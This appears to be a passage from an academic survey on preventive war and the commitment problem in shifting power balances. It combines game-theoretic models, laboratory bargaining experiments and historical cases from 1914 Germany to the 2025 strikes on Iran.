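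Kocher's example of mild and gradual change is the growth of Japan and West Germany relative to the United States in the 1980s. In his account, the United States never considered either country a security threat. Both countries had also decided not to build powerful armed forces, so the example cannot show how much the slow pace of change contributed to the lack of alarm.

Scholars disagree about how peaceful the world is under unipolarity, a system with only one great power. William Wohlforth argues that other states have so much to lose by opposing the dominant power that they will side with it, leaving it no one to fight. In *Unrest Assured* (2011/12), Monteiro agrees that most states will accommodate the dominant power but expects some minor powers to resist, because they cannot be sure that it will stay moderate and no other great power can protect them. He calculates that great powers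 spent 18 per cent of their years at war from 1816 to 1945 and 16 per cent from 1946 to 1989. The United States, the only great power in his data after 1989, was at war in 13 of the 22 years to 2011, or 59 per cent.

Those 22 years cover a single country, so they cannot show that dominance in general causes war. They are evidence against the idea that a completed shift in power brings peace by itself. But Monteiro attributes the wars to uncertainty about what the dominant state wants and will tolerate, which the model leaves out. So his evidence is compatible with the model's result that a weak state will accept poor terms instead of fighting when both sides know the facts.

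Libya was a weak state that accepted a promise it could not enforce. According to Cebul and colleagues, Muammar al-Gadhafi gave up his nuclear programme in 2003 only after Washington had promised, at his repeated request, not to seek his overthrow. The agreement looked like a success for eight years, but in 2011 the United States intervened militarily against his government, and they think this arguably broke its promise.

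### States that could break a promise but keep it

The model assumes that each state always wants more of the prize. Powell calls a state dissatisfied if it prefers fighting to what it has, and under his assumptions a state with 0.40 of the prize becomes dissatisfied once its chance of winning passes 0.5. If the state had no use for more than 0.40, even certain victory would bring it nothing it wants, and it would keep a 60–40 agreement however strong it became. For its promise of restraint to be credible, its rival would still have to know this and expect it to remain true under later governments.

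According to Cebul and colleagues, after defeating Austria and France, Otto von Bismarck declined to annex Austrian territory and made a series of treaties to persuade other powers that Germany wanted no further changes. They credit this policy with delaying an alliance between France and Russia for decades, until his successors undermined it. Bismarck's restraint had limits, since Germany took Alsace-Lorraine from France in 1871. The case suggests that neighbours can believe a satisfied state for a long time, but that one leader cannot guarantee the policy of the next.

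A dominant state that does want more may still gain by accepting limits. In *After Victory*, Ikenberry (2000) studies states that emerge from a major war with a "windfall" of power. Such a state can dominate weaker states, withdraw, or try to build a lasting order that they will accept. To build that order, it has to convince them that it will neither dominate nor abandon them. Ikenberry argues that it can do this through alliances and other institutions that "limit the returns to power", much as a constitution limits what the winner of an election can do to the loser.

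His argument appears to reverse the claim that a larger lead makes restraint harder to promise. The wider the gap, the more easily the leading state can give up short-term gains for long-term ones, and the more eager weaker states are for an agreement that protects them. He also argues that democracies bind themselves more credibly, because outsiders can see how they make decisions and try to influence them. In 1815, Britain led an attempt at a general security guarantee, which failed mainly because the states involved, most of them autocracies, could not make binding commitments. A deal was within reach in 1919, and he blames its failure largely on Woodrow Wilson's stubbornness and poor American diplomacy. After 1945, the United States had a larger lead than Britain had in 1815 or than it had itself in 1919, and it built the most extensive institutions of the three periods, including NATO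 and the Bretton Woods system.

These cases involve states that already lead, while the commitment problem concerns a state that is still rising. In a passage that Henry Nau quotes in Jervis, Nau and Schweller, *Institutionalized Disagreement*, Ikenberry explains that the leading state "enters the postwar period sitting on a declining power base". It accepts limits now so that the rules will still favour it when it is weaker. A rising state lacks this reason for restraint, because it expects to be stronger later and would usually do better to wait and write the rules then. Ikenberry's argument therefore gives little reason to believe a promise made by a state that is still rising.

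One of his examples does come close to the commitment problem. He argues that the declining Soviet Union accepted a united Germany inside NATO partly because Western institutions made Western states less likely to exploit its weakness. If so, institutions helped make a large shift in power against it tolerable. But the Soviet Union also had nuclear weapons, and by Monteiro's reasoning its ability to retaliate protected it regardless of anyone's promises, so we can't tell from this case whether institutions or nuclear weapons mattered more.

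Schweller, in *The Problem of International Order Revisited*, praises Ikenberry's account of postwar strategy but doubts that institutions can restrain a dominant state. He argues that an institution either serves strong states and binds only weak ones, or is independent of strong states and cannot bind them. He thinks shared goals and trust in American intentions kept the other democracies from turning against the United States after the Cold War. In his reply in *Institutionalized Disagreement*, he cites American military action in Haiti, Somalia, the Persian Gulf, the Balkans and Afghanistan as evidence that institutions did not bind the United States.

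Robert Jervis concedes in the same exchange that institutions are too weak to stop a major power that has decided to break the rules. He argues that institutions work earlier, by shaping what its leaders want and what means they have. He cites research on a similar effect within states. British, German and American forces disliked and neglected chemical weapons between the world wars, so the weapons were a less attractive option when war came. This seems the most promising part of the case for institutions, because a state that never acquired the means to exploit its lead would gain less by breaking its promise. Schweller replies that claims of such influence are hard to disprove. He suggests checking whether states follow an institution's rules more closely over time even as its leading member declines.

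Ikenberry reconsidered the book in *Reflections on After Victory* (2019), in light of the Iraq War, the rise of China and what he calls the Trump administration's "radical assault" on the postwar order. That description poses a problem for the argument that institutions can hold a dominant state to its commitments, because the challenge came from the state that had led their creation.

Even if Ikenberry is right about the Western allies, his evidence may not apply to a rival. Glaser (2019) criticises the wider concept of a liberal international order for focusing on relations among the order's members and neglecting their relations with outside states. The allies that accepted American leadership after 1945 had a place in the order's institutions and ways to influence American decisions. A declining state outside those institutions has neither, and it is the one that must decide whether to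 fight before the shift in power is complete.

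## Why does the rising state not limit its own rise?

A rising state that cannot credibly promise how it will use its power could instead offer to have less of it. It might cancel an arms programme, pull troops back from a border or accept a ceiling on its navy. Most models of preventive war, including Powell's, leave this option out. Chadefaux (2011), in *Bargaining over power*, considers the omission implausible because governments have long bargained over weapons, bases and borders. He asks whether the commitment problem remains when states can bargain over their power.

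### Bargaining over the sources of power

In Chadefaux's model, one state makes a proposal in each of two periods, and the other either accepts it or goes to war. The proposal divides a territory, as in the standard model, but it also divides a stock of military resources. The resources a state holds after the first period's deal determine its chance of winning a war in the second. Both states know all the facts, they can divide the resources as finely as they like, and a small transfer changes the odds of winning only a little.

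Chadefaux proves that under these conditions the states never fight, however large or rapid the shift would otherwise have been. He concludes that a shift in power between two states cannot by itself explain war. Something must also prevent them from bargaining over the shift or make it not worthwhile to do so.

A rising state might accept a limit on its strength to avoid being attacked. In the running example, if its chance of winning is going to rise from 0.3 to 0.7, the declining state attacks at once and the rising state can expect 4.8. Suppose instead that it gives up enough weapons to keep its chance at 0.4. Fighting would then get it only 0.32 a year, so it has no reason to break a 60–40 split that gives it 0.4 a year, or 8 in total. The declining state gets 12 instead of 11.2, and the rising state gives up only strength that its rival would have fought to prevent.

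Demilitarised zones apply this idea to surprise attack. Keeping troops away from a border leaves both armies intact but reduces what either could gain by striking first. Chadefaux's examples include the German Rhineland after 1919 and the zone that has divided Korea since 1953. In October 2002, India and Pakistan eased a crisis by withdrawing troops from their common border. But such steps are easy to undo. On 30 July 1914 the French prime minister, René Viviani, ordered French forces to stay 10 kilometres from the German border, and General Joffre later reversed the order. Germany sent troops back into the Rhineland in 1936.

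Abandoned arms programmes limit power for longer, because a fleet takes years to build and its crews take years to train. In the eighteenth century the French minister Choiseul rebuilt the navy to only two-thirds the size of Britain's, to avoid provoking a preventive attack. After the First World War the United States announced that it would build a navy "second to none", and it had the money to do so. Instead it called a conference, and under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 the signatories limited their fleets. The agreement involved destroying 15 existing ships and 11 unfinished ones.

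The treaty shows that a state about to take the lead will sometimes give up part of that lead, but it is much less clear whether the treaty prevented a war. Chadefaux cites officials who took the danger seriously, including Edward House, an adviser to President Wilson, who compared Anglo-American relations in 1919 with Anglo-German relations before 1914. But their concern is weak evidence that Britain would have attacked.

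States have also tried to control the sources of military power. In 1951, France and West Germany were among the countries that put their coal and steel industries under a joint High Authority. It could inspect and fine but could not physically force anyone to comply. Chadefaux thinks its value lay in early warning, since a member that kept breaking its precise rules would reveal hostile intentions. West Germany's economy could keep growing under this arrangement, whereas the Versailles treaty had held back Germany's economy.

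Such agreements need not be fair to everyone. Russian victories over Turkey in 1769 alarmed Austria, so Russia looked for a way to compensate it, and in 1772 the powers restored the balance by partitioning Poland.

Chadefaux suspects that states limit themselves much more often than the record shows. A government that expects a build-up to provoke its neighbours may never begin it, and then there is no treaty for historians to find. This is plausible, but it makes his argument hard to test, because he can count the absence of a crisis as a success.

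### Why the bargain can fail

A state cannot hand over some sources of its power, such as its soldiers' morale, its experience or its engineers' knowledge. Chadefaux thinks this matters little, because these qualities win wars only in combination with material resources, so a state can offset them by giving up more weapons or territory. Capabilities that cannot be divided are a bigger problem. A first nuclear weapon shifts the balance of power abruptly, and the rising state may have to choose between a concession too small to satisfy its rival and one so large that it puts itself in danger.

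The same asset may also provide both wealth and power. A government might scrap warships to reassure a neighbour, but Chadefaux doubts that China would slow its economy for that purpose. In a version of the model where territory is both the prize and the source of strength, he finds that war can occur if the rising state cares less about the future than the declining one. The declining state then wants a large concession now to protect its later position, and its impatient rival refuses. He suggests that if autocrats are more patient, a rising democracy facing a declining autocracy might be the most dangerous pair. He concedes that nobody can observe patience well enough to check.

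Third parties also make a state less willing to limit its rise, because disarming to reassure one rival weakens it against its other neighbours. Suppose the arms cut that holds the rising state's chance of winning against the declining state at 0.4 also lowers its chance against a third state from 0.6 to 0.4, in a separate dispute over an equally valuable prize. What it could get by fighting the third state falls by 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 a year, which from next year on has a present value of 0.95 × 0.16 × 20 = 3.04. Avoiding war with the declining state is worth 8 − 4.8 = 3.2, so the bargain is barely worthwhile. With two such neighbours, the rising state would lose 6.08 and do better to keep its weapons and fight. These figures ignore how the war itself would affect the other disputes. Chadefaux includes this effect in his three-state model and reaches the same conclusion, that a state with more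 neighbours loses more by making concessions.

Domestic politics can block an agreement too. In 1930 the Japanese prime minister, Hamaguchi, signed a successor to the Washington treaty. Many on the right and in the army considered the new treaty treason, and an assailant tried to kill him later that year. A later leader may also value weapons for their own sake and abandon the limits. According to New Books Network's summary, however, Jane Vaynman's book *Enemies in Agreement* (2026) argues that uncertainty created by a change of leadership or social unrest can make arms control possible.

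### Concessions that strengthen the other side

If states are bargaining over a source of power, each concession makes the next demand harder to resist. Even so, *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power* (Fearon 1996) shows that the weaker state usually will not fight over the first concession.

In each period of his model, one state takes a share of the territory, and the other accepts this or goes to war. The territory each state held in the previous period determines its chance of winning. The state making demands takes just enough to leave its rival indifferent between accepting and fighting. In the simplest case, where a state's chance of winning equals its share of the territory, it can increase its share each period by

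c(1 − δ)²,

where c is what a war would cost its rival.

Suppose the demanding state holds 0.3 of the territory, δ is 0.95, and a war would cost its rival as much as four years of the whole territory's revenue. (Fearon treats this cost as a fixed amount instead of a fraction of the prize.) Each year's slice is then 4 × 0.0025 = 0.01. The rival expects 0.7 × 20 − 4 = 10 from fighting now. If it gives up the slice, it gets 0.69 this year and can still fight next year for 0.69 × 20 − 4 = 9.8, for a total of 0.69 + 0.95 × 9.8 = 10. It gains nothing by fighting this year, and the same is true each following year, so after 70 years it has lost everything without a war.

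If territory did not affect power, the same state could demand 0.20 at once, but it would then stop. Because territory does affect later bargaining, the rival resists large demands much harder, so the state needs 20 years to gain as much, and it then keeps demanding more.

The state that starts out larger gradually absorbs the smaller one if a small gain in territory greatly improves the odds of winning a war. If the gain improves them only slightly, the border tends to settle at a roughly even division. Fearon finds that this pattern holds under many bargaining rules.

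The exception is territory that suddenly gives a state much more power, such as a foothold across a river from which it could quickly conquer the rest. A state that prefers war to the current border might be satisfied with a small concession, but because it cannot credibly promise to stop there, its rival may refuse to concede anything. Territory that cannot be divided has a similar effect. Chadefaux adds that Fearon's peaceful result also requires both states to value the future equally.

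In Fearon's model, peace lasts because the weaker state loses too little each year to justify a war. Peace does not depend on either state's restraint. The stronger state never promises to stop taking more, and in the simplest case it never stops.

### Rises that governments choose

Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro's article *Known Unknowns* (2014) goes further. In Kocher's summary, it argues that shifts in power large and fast enough to threaten war almost always come from a decision to build new military capabilities and hardly ever from uneven economic growth. Iran's economy has not been gaining on that of the United States, but an Iranian nuclear weapon would transform relations between the two countries.

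New weapons take time to become usable, so a declining state that sees its rival start a weapons programme can launch a preventive war before the weapons are ready. If the declining state can see the arming, the rival expects this attack and does not start, so power does not shift and no war takes place. War therefore requires some doubt about whether the rival is arming.

In the running example, suppose the states have a 60–40 split, and the rising state can raise its chance of winning from 0.3 to 0.7 next year only by spending 1 on weapons now. The table shows what each side can expect.

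| | Rising state arms | Rising state does not arm |
|---|---|---|
| Declining state attacks | Declining 11.2, rising 3.8 | Declining 11.2, rising 4.8 |
| Declining state waits | Declining 8.96, rising 10.04 | Declining 12, rising 8 |

If the declining state can see what its rival is doing, it will attack a rival that arms, because it gets 11.2 from attacking and only 8.96 from not attacking. The rising state would then get 3.8 from arming instead of 8 from not arming, so it does not arm.

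If the declining state cannot see whether the rising state is arming, neither side can always make the same choice. If the declining state always waited, the rising state would arm in secret, and if the rising state always armed, the declining state would attack. In the equilibrium, the rising state arms with a probability of about 0.26 and the declining state attacks with a probability of about 0.67. In almost half of all cases, the declining state attacks a rival that is not arming, which Debs and Monteiro call a "mistaken" war.

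Their result applies only when a government can choose whether its state rises. Growth that nobody decided on still produces the older commitment problem, even when both sides know all the facts. The threat of attack must also be believable. Kocher expects the United States to be able to deter China from building a navy of global reach, because the work would be visible and take decades. That seems too optimistic, because China has had nuclear weapons since 1964 and few governments would believe a threat to attack it over shipbuilding.

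### The Iraq war as a test

In *What Caused the Iraq War?*, Debs and Monteiro (2013) use their theory to explain the American invasion of Iraq in 2003. They argue that American dominance after the Cold War made preventive war easier, because no other great power was likely to intervene. It also meant that a hostile state would shift the balance of power further if it acquired weapons of mass destruction. The attacks of 11 September 2001 then made such weapons seem more dangerous and made Washington less confident of detecting a programme in time. North Korea and Iran could have done more harm to the United States and its allies, which helps to explain why Washington attacked Iraq instead.

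The political scientist David Lake objected on the blog The Duck of Minerva that there was little uncertainty, because practically everyone in the Bush administration was convinced that Iraq was developing weapons of mass destruction. Debs and Monteiro reply that officials could not rule out that Iraq was arming, though they were not certain of it, and that this was enough. It would be enough in the running example, where the declining state gains by attacking whenever it puts the probability of arming above about 0.26. But if Lake is right about what officials believed, the theory still has to explain why they were so sure of something false. Lake looks to psychology for the explanation.

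Saddam Hussein's behaviour is also puzzling, because a government with nothing to hide should have wanted to prove it. Lake thinks he kept his weapons programmes ambiguous to deter Iran and a possible revolt by Iraq's Shia majority. Braut-Hegghammer's *Cheater's Dilemma* (2020) offers a different account, in which further disclosures from 1991 made an end to sanctions unlikely, but continued denial also prevented it. Iraq therefore had no assurance that openness would be rewarded, and its leaders also had trouble controlling their own officials. Debs and Monteiro accept that misperception and multiple audiences belong in the history of the war, but they do not think either was necessary for it to happen.

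William Spaniel, who helped develop the "grand bargain" model, raised a harder objection. He says Iraq began to cooperate seriously in mid-February 2003, after 100,000 American troops had arrived in Kuwait. Hans Blix, who led the United Nations inspectors, later recalled that his Iraqi counterparts became "almost frantic" in their efforts to supply material. If uncertainty had been the problem, Washington should have used this opening to negotiate, but it went to war the following month.

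Debs and Monteiro answer that Blix's reports were ambiguous until the end. They add that even certain knowledge that Iraq had no programme in March 2003 might not have prevented the war, because the United States could still have doubted its ability to detect a later one. This reply preserves their theory but makes it harder to test. If no inspection could have removed that doubt, it is hard to say what evidence would count against it.

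Spaniel also argues more broadly that inspections can help even if they never give a complete picture. They close off the easiest places to build weapons and so make arming more expensive, which can make a promise not to arm credible. In the running example, if secret arming cost more than 3.04 instead of 1, the 60–40 split alone would remove the rising state's reason to arm. If it cost between 2.28 and 3.04, the declining state could prevent arming by offering a slightly larger share, at most 0.44 a year. Below 2.28, the necessary share would leave the declining state worse off than war.

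The theory also requires that decision-makers expect a preventive war to be cheap and effective. The Bush administration expected this in Iraq, but Lake points out that it judged effectiveness only by whether the war would remove Saddam, and did not seriously consider what governing Iraq would cost. That expectation can be an input to the model, but the model cannot explain why it was so wrong.

Historians disagree about the motive for the invasion. *Why Did the United States Invade Iraq?* (2023) divides the scholarship into a security school, which emphasises weapons and terrorism, and a hegemony school, which holds that the United States invaded to preserve and extend its dominance. If the hegemony school is right, uncertainty about Iraqi weapons was not the main cause. The case shows how a state could attack a rival that was not arming, which the older model does not explain, but it does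 not establish that the United States invaded for the reasons Debs and Monteiro give.

### How can fighting solve the problem?

If states go to war because they cannot trust each other's promises, it is unclear why they can later make peace by relying on such promises. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2006), in *The Armed Peace*, argue that the standard theory does not explain this well. It treats war as a gamble that eliminates one side, and the commitment problem with it. But by their count, 67 of the 104 wars between states from 1816 to 1991 ended before either side had won a total military victory. If the commitment problem was still there when the fighting stopped, it can hardly have caused the war.

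In one model, war is a series of battles, and the two sides can negotiate between battles. Any settlement gives each side a chance to attack while the other is off guard, so peace lasts only if both sides expect a surprise attack to lead to enough further fighting to make the attack unprofitable.

In their worked example, each side starts with resources of 30 and they dispute a prize worth 12, for a total of 72. Each battle uses up 1 unit of each side's resources and has a 0.18 chance of ending the war by making one side collapse. A surprise attack doubles the attacker's chance of defeating the other side in that battle, from 0.09 to 0.18. In the first battle, this adds 0.09 × 70 = 6.3 to the attacker's expected payoff, because the winner takes the 70 left after the battle's losses. After 12 battles the total has fallen to 48, and surprise adds only about 4.1. Both sides can then settle,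 because too little is left to tempt either into breaking the agreement.

An equal division at that point gives each side 24, less than the 30 it would have kept by conceding the prize at the start. Both can foresee this and still fight, partly because both would settle at the first good opportunity. Neither can therefore credibly threaten a long war to punish a surprise attack, so the early settlements fail.

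This is a possible answer to the puzzle, but the example fits the historical record poorly. The chance that both sides survive 12 battles is 0.82¹², or about 9 per cent, so with these numbers most wars would end in the collapse of one side. The model also concerns the advantage of surprise, not a lasting rise by one state. A preventive war may have a simpler solution, in which the attacker destroys the weapons programme it feared or makes peace on condition that its rival gives the programme up.

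### Why limits on arms are easier to believe

A state that has agreed to limit its arms can later rearm, so the limit is itself a promise. Chadefaux's model ends after two periods, so the rising state has no time to rebuild what it gave up. Real states do have time, and an agreed limit can collapse, as it did in the Rhineland.

Such a limit is still easier to believe than a promise about conduct, because the other side can respond to a breach before the shift in power is complete. If the rising state reaches 0.7 and then abandons the 60–40 split, war is worth only 0.24 a year to the declining state. If the rising state has agreed to stay at 0.4 and is caught building towards 0.7, war is still worth 0.6 × 0.8 × 20 = 9.6 to the declining state. That is more than the 8.96 it would get by letting the build-up continue, so it has reason to enforce the agreement. The ceiling in this example has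 to be below 0.44. At 0.5, war would be worth only 8 to the declining state, so the limit would not work. The ceiling must also apply to something that outsiders can observe and that takes long enough to build for them to react. Warships meet both conditions, but the Anglo-German naval talks of 1912 still failed.

Coe and Vaynman (2020), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that monitoring is the main obstacle to arms control. It has to reveal enough to show that a state is complying, but not so much that it endangers the state's security. An inspector who can confirm that a base holds no forbidden missiles may also learn how to attack it. They describe arms control as extremely rare in history, which is hard to reconcile with Chadefaux's view that states limit their power all the time, unless most of those limits are tacit.

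A rising state may also be unwilling to limit a technology because of its civilian uses. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, point out that almost all technology has both civilian and military applications, and states do not want to restrict the valuable civilian ones. A country can limit its battleships without giving up much else, but limiting a technology that its whole economy uses could do so much damage that the rising state would rather risk war.

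## Do history and experiments bear the theory out?

Powell's condition is hard to check against real cases because the historical record rarely shows how patient a government was or what odds its leaders gave themselves in a war. In a laboratory, researchers can set the odds and costs and see whether people fight when the theory predicts they will.

### Bargaining in the laboratory

Tingley (2011), in *The Dark Side of the Future*, gave students a problem close to the running example. One player proposed a division of a prize worth 1, and the other accepted it or fought. Fighting cost each player 0.2, and the winner took every later prize. The proposer's chance of winning a fight was 0.3 in the first round and 0.7 in later rounds. After each round, a computer randomly decided whether the pair would continue. The chance of continuing, which corresponds to δ, was 0.7 in one version and 0.3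 in the other.

When the game was likely to continue, the declining player could expect about 2.13 from fighting at once and at most 1.56 from peace, so the theory predicted war whatever the offer. When the game was likely to end soon, fighting was worth 0.80 and peace up to 1.07, so the theory predicted an offer of about 0.73 and no war.

Seventy-two students took part, half in each version. The second time they played, those with the long future rejected 63 per cent of first offers, against 51 per cent for the others. If the longer future made no difference, a gap at least that large would still appear about 8 per cent of the time. The gap was clearer among offers of at least 0.7, where the rejection rates were 61 and 35 per cent. The overall rates had been almost equal the first time, so the players apparently needed practice to anticipate what would happen later.

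A longer future led to more fighting in Tingley's game, as the theory of preventive war predicts. The gap was modest, but it is notable because a long future is usually thought to help cooperation. Players in the short version fought half the time, though the theory predicted peace. Some had good reason to fight, since the average offer was only 0.63, but a third of the generous offers failed too.

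Both of Tingley's versions contained a commitment problem, but Quek (2013), in *Rationalist Causes of War*, included a version without one. Seventy Harvard students bargained over 10 points. A war in the first stage would give each side 5 points, and a war in the second would give the rising player 7 and the declining player 3, minus 2 points each for fighting. In some rounds the rising player's first demand was binding, while in others the player could raise it after the shift in power.

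In Quek's experiment, 20 per cent of games with binding demands ended in war, compared with 59 per cent of games without them. Rising players who were free to go back on their word did so 93 per cent of the time, and 89 per cent of the wars without enforcement began in the first stage, before power shifted. Quek switched the rules halfway through. When players lost enforcement, the share of games ending in war rose from 22 to 67 per cent between one round and the next, and when they gained it, the share fell from 63 to 25 per cent. Hiding each player's cost of war from the other made almost no difference, though the possible costs covered only a narrow range.

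In Quek's game, a first-stage agreement paid nothing by itself, so the rising player could offer only a promise. The game is therefore a good test of whether people distrust such promises, but a poorer test of Powell's condition, which is about whether a rising state can hand over enough today to make up for what it will take later.

Abbink, Dong and Huang (2022), in *Preventive Wars*, allowed such payments. In each of two stages, the rising player offered part of a pot of 10 tokens. The declining player could accept or fight for all 20 tokens, and fighting usually cost each side 5. In the basic version, the declining player's chance of winning fell from 0.8 to 0.3. Fighting immediately was worth 0.8 × 20 − 5 = 11 tokens on average, one more than the rising player could offer in the first stage. Lowering the initial chance to 0.7 reduced this to 9, which the rising player could match.

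| Version of the game | Does the theory predict war? | Games with a war in the first stage |
|---|---|---|
| Declining player's chance falls from 0.8 to 0.3 | Yes | 56.6% |
| Chance falls from 0.7 to 0.3 | No | 41.0% |
| Second-stage offer is binding | No | 44.3% |
| Fighting costs 1 token each | Yes | 71.8% |
| Fighting costs 9 tokens each | No | 26.8% |
| Players can chat for two minutes first | Yes | 28.9% |
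| Same two players for 20 rounds | Yes | 37.4% |

Larger shifts, cheaper wars and the lack of a binding offer all led to more fighting, as predicted. The cost of war had the largest effect. When fighting cost 9 tokens and the rising player handed over the whole first pot, the declining player fought only 7.8 per cent of the time. Binding offers reduced fighting less than predicted, partly because rising players offered less than the necessary 11 tokens in 42 per cent of cases.

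Letting players chat for two minutes halved the rate of war. This result is harder to reconcile with the theory, in which unenforceable talk is worthless. Declining players paid no measurable attention to the rising player's announced plan for the second stage, but pairs who could talk tended to settle on an equal division of the total, with the declining player getting either 10 tokens in the first stage and none in the second, or 5 in each. The second arrangement requires some trust, and declining players rejected a first offer of 5 about 31 per cent of the time after chatting, compared with 66 per cent in the basic version.

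Jiang, Villeval and colleagues (2025), in *War and Peace*, found that the outlook for the prize also matters. Over 21 rounds, one player's strength rose from 0.2 to 0.8 while the other's fell. Either player could challenge an equal split, but a challenge destroyed part of the prize and divided the rest according to strength. The theory predicted the same pattern of challenges whether the prize was growing or shrinking over time, but conflict was highest when it was shrinking and lowest when it was growing. However, a challenge could not stop the shift in strength, so challenging early let a player exploit present strength but not prevent later decline. Dong and Huang (2026), in *Pre-Analysis Plan*, have designed a closer test of the theory, in which economic integration enlarges the prize but speeds up the shift.

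These experiments support the theory's account of what makes war more or less likely, but not so much its prediction of a sharp threshold between certain war and certain peace. The players were mostly students competing for small sums, and nobody knows how closely their behaviour resembles that of cabinets deciding whether to go to war.

### Measuring expectations

Statistical studies of real wars have a different problem. The theory concerns the power that leaders expect a rival to have, but the usual data record the power it turned out to have. If a preventive war succeeds, the rival never rises, so the later data don't show the expected shift that caused the war.

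Bell and Johnson's *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War* (2015) models leaders' expectations of future power and finds that states with greater expected future power are more likely to be attacked. The theory predicts this pattern, but a statistical estimate cannot show that leaders held the expectations attributed to them, or that the attacker would have accepted a binding promise if one had been available.

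Nuclear programmes make the expected shift in power easier to identify, because the effect of acquiring a bomb is obvious. *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps 2010) covers all the cases between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered it. Attacks were more likely when a government believed that the other state might use nuclear weapons or behave aggressively in other ways. The findings challenge the view that fear of retaliation or international condemnation deters attackers.

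This is only partly what the theory predicts. Levy treats power as the main issue in preventive war and specific conflicts of interest as secondary. But a bomb shifts power whoever builds it, and the United States did not attack the British or French programmes. Beliefs about a rival's aims evidently decide which shifts a government regards as dangerous. The weak effect of expected retaliation also fits the model poorly, because a more destructive war should make an attack less attractive. Some of the attacks, such as the Allied raids on heavy-water production in occupied Norway, came during existing wars, so they cannot show that fear of a future bomb starts wars.

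In *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War*, Bas and Coe (2016) model a state that watches another's nuclear programme through imperfect intelligence and waits to attack until a bomb seems imminent. It waits because the programme may stall, but the other state may finish a weapon before it realises. Bas and Coe report that the evidence fits their model and contradicts earlier studies.

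Bas and Coe argue that a deal to stop a nuclear weapons programme is possible only if damaging conflict would otherwise follow. They expect deals either early, when the programme is rudimentary, or late, when it seems close to success. A late deal has to be more generous, but the threat of immediate attack enforces it. The 1994 agreement that froze North Korea's plutonium programme, after Washington had considered bombing the reactor, looks like a late deal. It broke down in 2002.

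### Peaceful shifts leave fewer records

In the best-known count of historical cases, Graham Allison identified 16 contests between a rising and an established power over 500 years and found that 12 ended in war. Jiang and colleagues, who report this count, also cite critics who deny that such contests must end in war.

A count like this depends on which shifts historians notice. War leads governments to publish their documents, and defeat may open their archives fully. Former ministers write memoirs arguing that they had no choice. A government that watched a rival grow and did nothing has less reason to record its worries, and fewer historians look for them.

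Historians can greatly overestimate how often fear leads to war if evidence of fear is easier to find in cases that ended in war. Suppose that 60 governments feared a rival's rise and 10 of them, or 17 per cent, went to war. If historians find evidence of fear in 9 of the 10 wars but only 10 of the 50 peaceful cases, they will know of 19 fearful governments, 9 of which fought, and the rate will seem to be 47 per cent.

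The data are also biased in the other direction. Chadefaux suspects that many states never began a build-up because they feared an attack, and no data set includes those cases. A fair test therefore has to look closely at peaceful cases as well as wars. Allison lists four peaceful cases, including the Cold War and Britain's acceptance of American growth.

### Germany in 1914 and Japan in 1941

For Germany in 1914, the theory predicts war if its leaders expected Russia to become much stronger soon, thought they could still win, and believed that no Russian promise would protect them. There is good evidence that they expected the shift. Russia had adopted a programme to enlarge its peacetime army by about 40 per cent by 1917, and French loans were paying for railways that would bring Russian troops to the German border faster. Germany planned to defeat France before Russia could fully mobilise,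 so faster Russian trains could abruptly reduce Germany's chances of winning even if the Russian economy grew slowly.

Gottlieb von Jagow, Germany's foreign secretary, wrote that Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the general staff, told him in the spring of 1914 that Russia would finish arming in two or three years and that Germany should fight before then. Jagow says he refused. In July, Chancellor Bethmann Hollweg described Russia's growth as an ever heavier nightmare, according to the diary of his aide Kurt Riezler. Both sources are imperfect, since Jagow wrote his account after the war and historians dispute whether Riezler later rewrote his July entries.

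Scholars also disagree about what Germany's fear of Russia explains. In the 1960s Fritz Fischer argued that German leaders wanted war to win world power and protect the conservative order at home. Gerhard Ritter replied that they acted defensively and misjudged the risks. The political scientist Dale Copeland thinks German leaders deliberately brought the war about, mainly because they feared Russia. Christopher Clark holds several governments responsible.

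The domestic explanation is hard to reconcile with Bethmann's statement in June 1914 that a war would strengthen the Social Democrats and topple thrones. Misjudgment is a better explanation. On the night of 29 July, when Britain seemed likely to fight, Bethmann pressed Austria-Hungary to accept mediation. Copeland regards this as an attempt to shift the blame, but it is also what one would expect from a chancellor who had gambled on Russia giving way.

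Two further facts count against a purely preventive reading. After its defeat by Japan and the revolution of 1905, Russia was far weaker than in 1914 and likely to recover, yet Germany did not attack. Moltke also warned in July 1914 that a general war would ruin European civilisation for decades. In the running example, war is never worthwhile for patient states if it destroys half of what they are fighting over. Either Moltke's colleagues did not believe him or they were not weighing the destruction as the model assumes. The theory helps to explain why Berlin preferred a crisis in 1914 to one in 1917, but it cannot explain the world war without also assuming a good deal of misjudgment.

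Japan's decision for war in 1941 allows a sharper comparison because the expected shift in power came suddenly. Quek discusses it alongside the laboratory results in *Rationalist Experiments on War* (2015). Japan depended on imported oil, so when the United States imposed an oil embargo, Japan's leaders could expect their military strength to decline. Quek compares records of their deliberations before and after the embargo and finds that they quickly moved to an active pro-war position. But Japan could have regained access to oil by withdrawing from China, and the army's refusal to do so owed much to ideology and to its own standing at home.

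### From Osirak to Iran

The theory predicts that a state will attack a hostile rival that is close to building a nuclear bomb if it can destroy the rival's programme at an acceptable cost. Israel's bombing of the Osirak reactor near Baghdad in June 1981 fits this prediction well. Iraq had bought the reactor from France and would soon have started it up, after which an attack could have spread radioactive material.

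Politics explains the date about as well. Prime Minister Menachem Begin faced an election three weeks later and doubted that his opponent would order the raid. The memory of the Holocaust also made him unwilling to accept even a small risk from the reactor. The danger itself is disputed, since the reactor was poorly suited to making plutonium for weapons and was subject to international inspection. Braut-Hegghammer has argued that Iraq had no firm weapons programme before the raid and began a secret one because of it, which would mean that the attack sped up the shift in power it was meant to prevent.

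Israel destroyed a reactor in Syria in 2007, and Syria did not retaliate. On 13 June 2025 Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites and military leadership, and nine days later the United States bombed three of the sites. Iran had more than 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, which is close to weapons grade. Israel attacked when it thought a bomb was close, as Bas and Coe's model would predict, although American intelligence had told Congress in March that Iran was not building one.

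The opportunity created by Iran's weakness explains the timing of the attack at least as well as the nuclear programme does. Over the previous year, Israel had crippled Iran's ally Hezbollah and damaged Iranian air defences, and the Syrian government, another ally, had fallen. Iran was weaker than it had been for many years. The theory also applies to such temporary weakness, so the attack does not show how much the nuclear programme mattered by itself.

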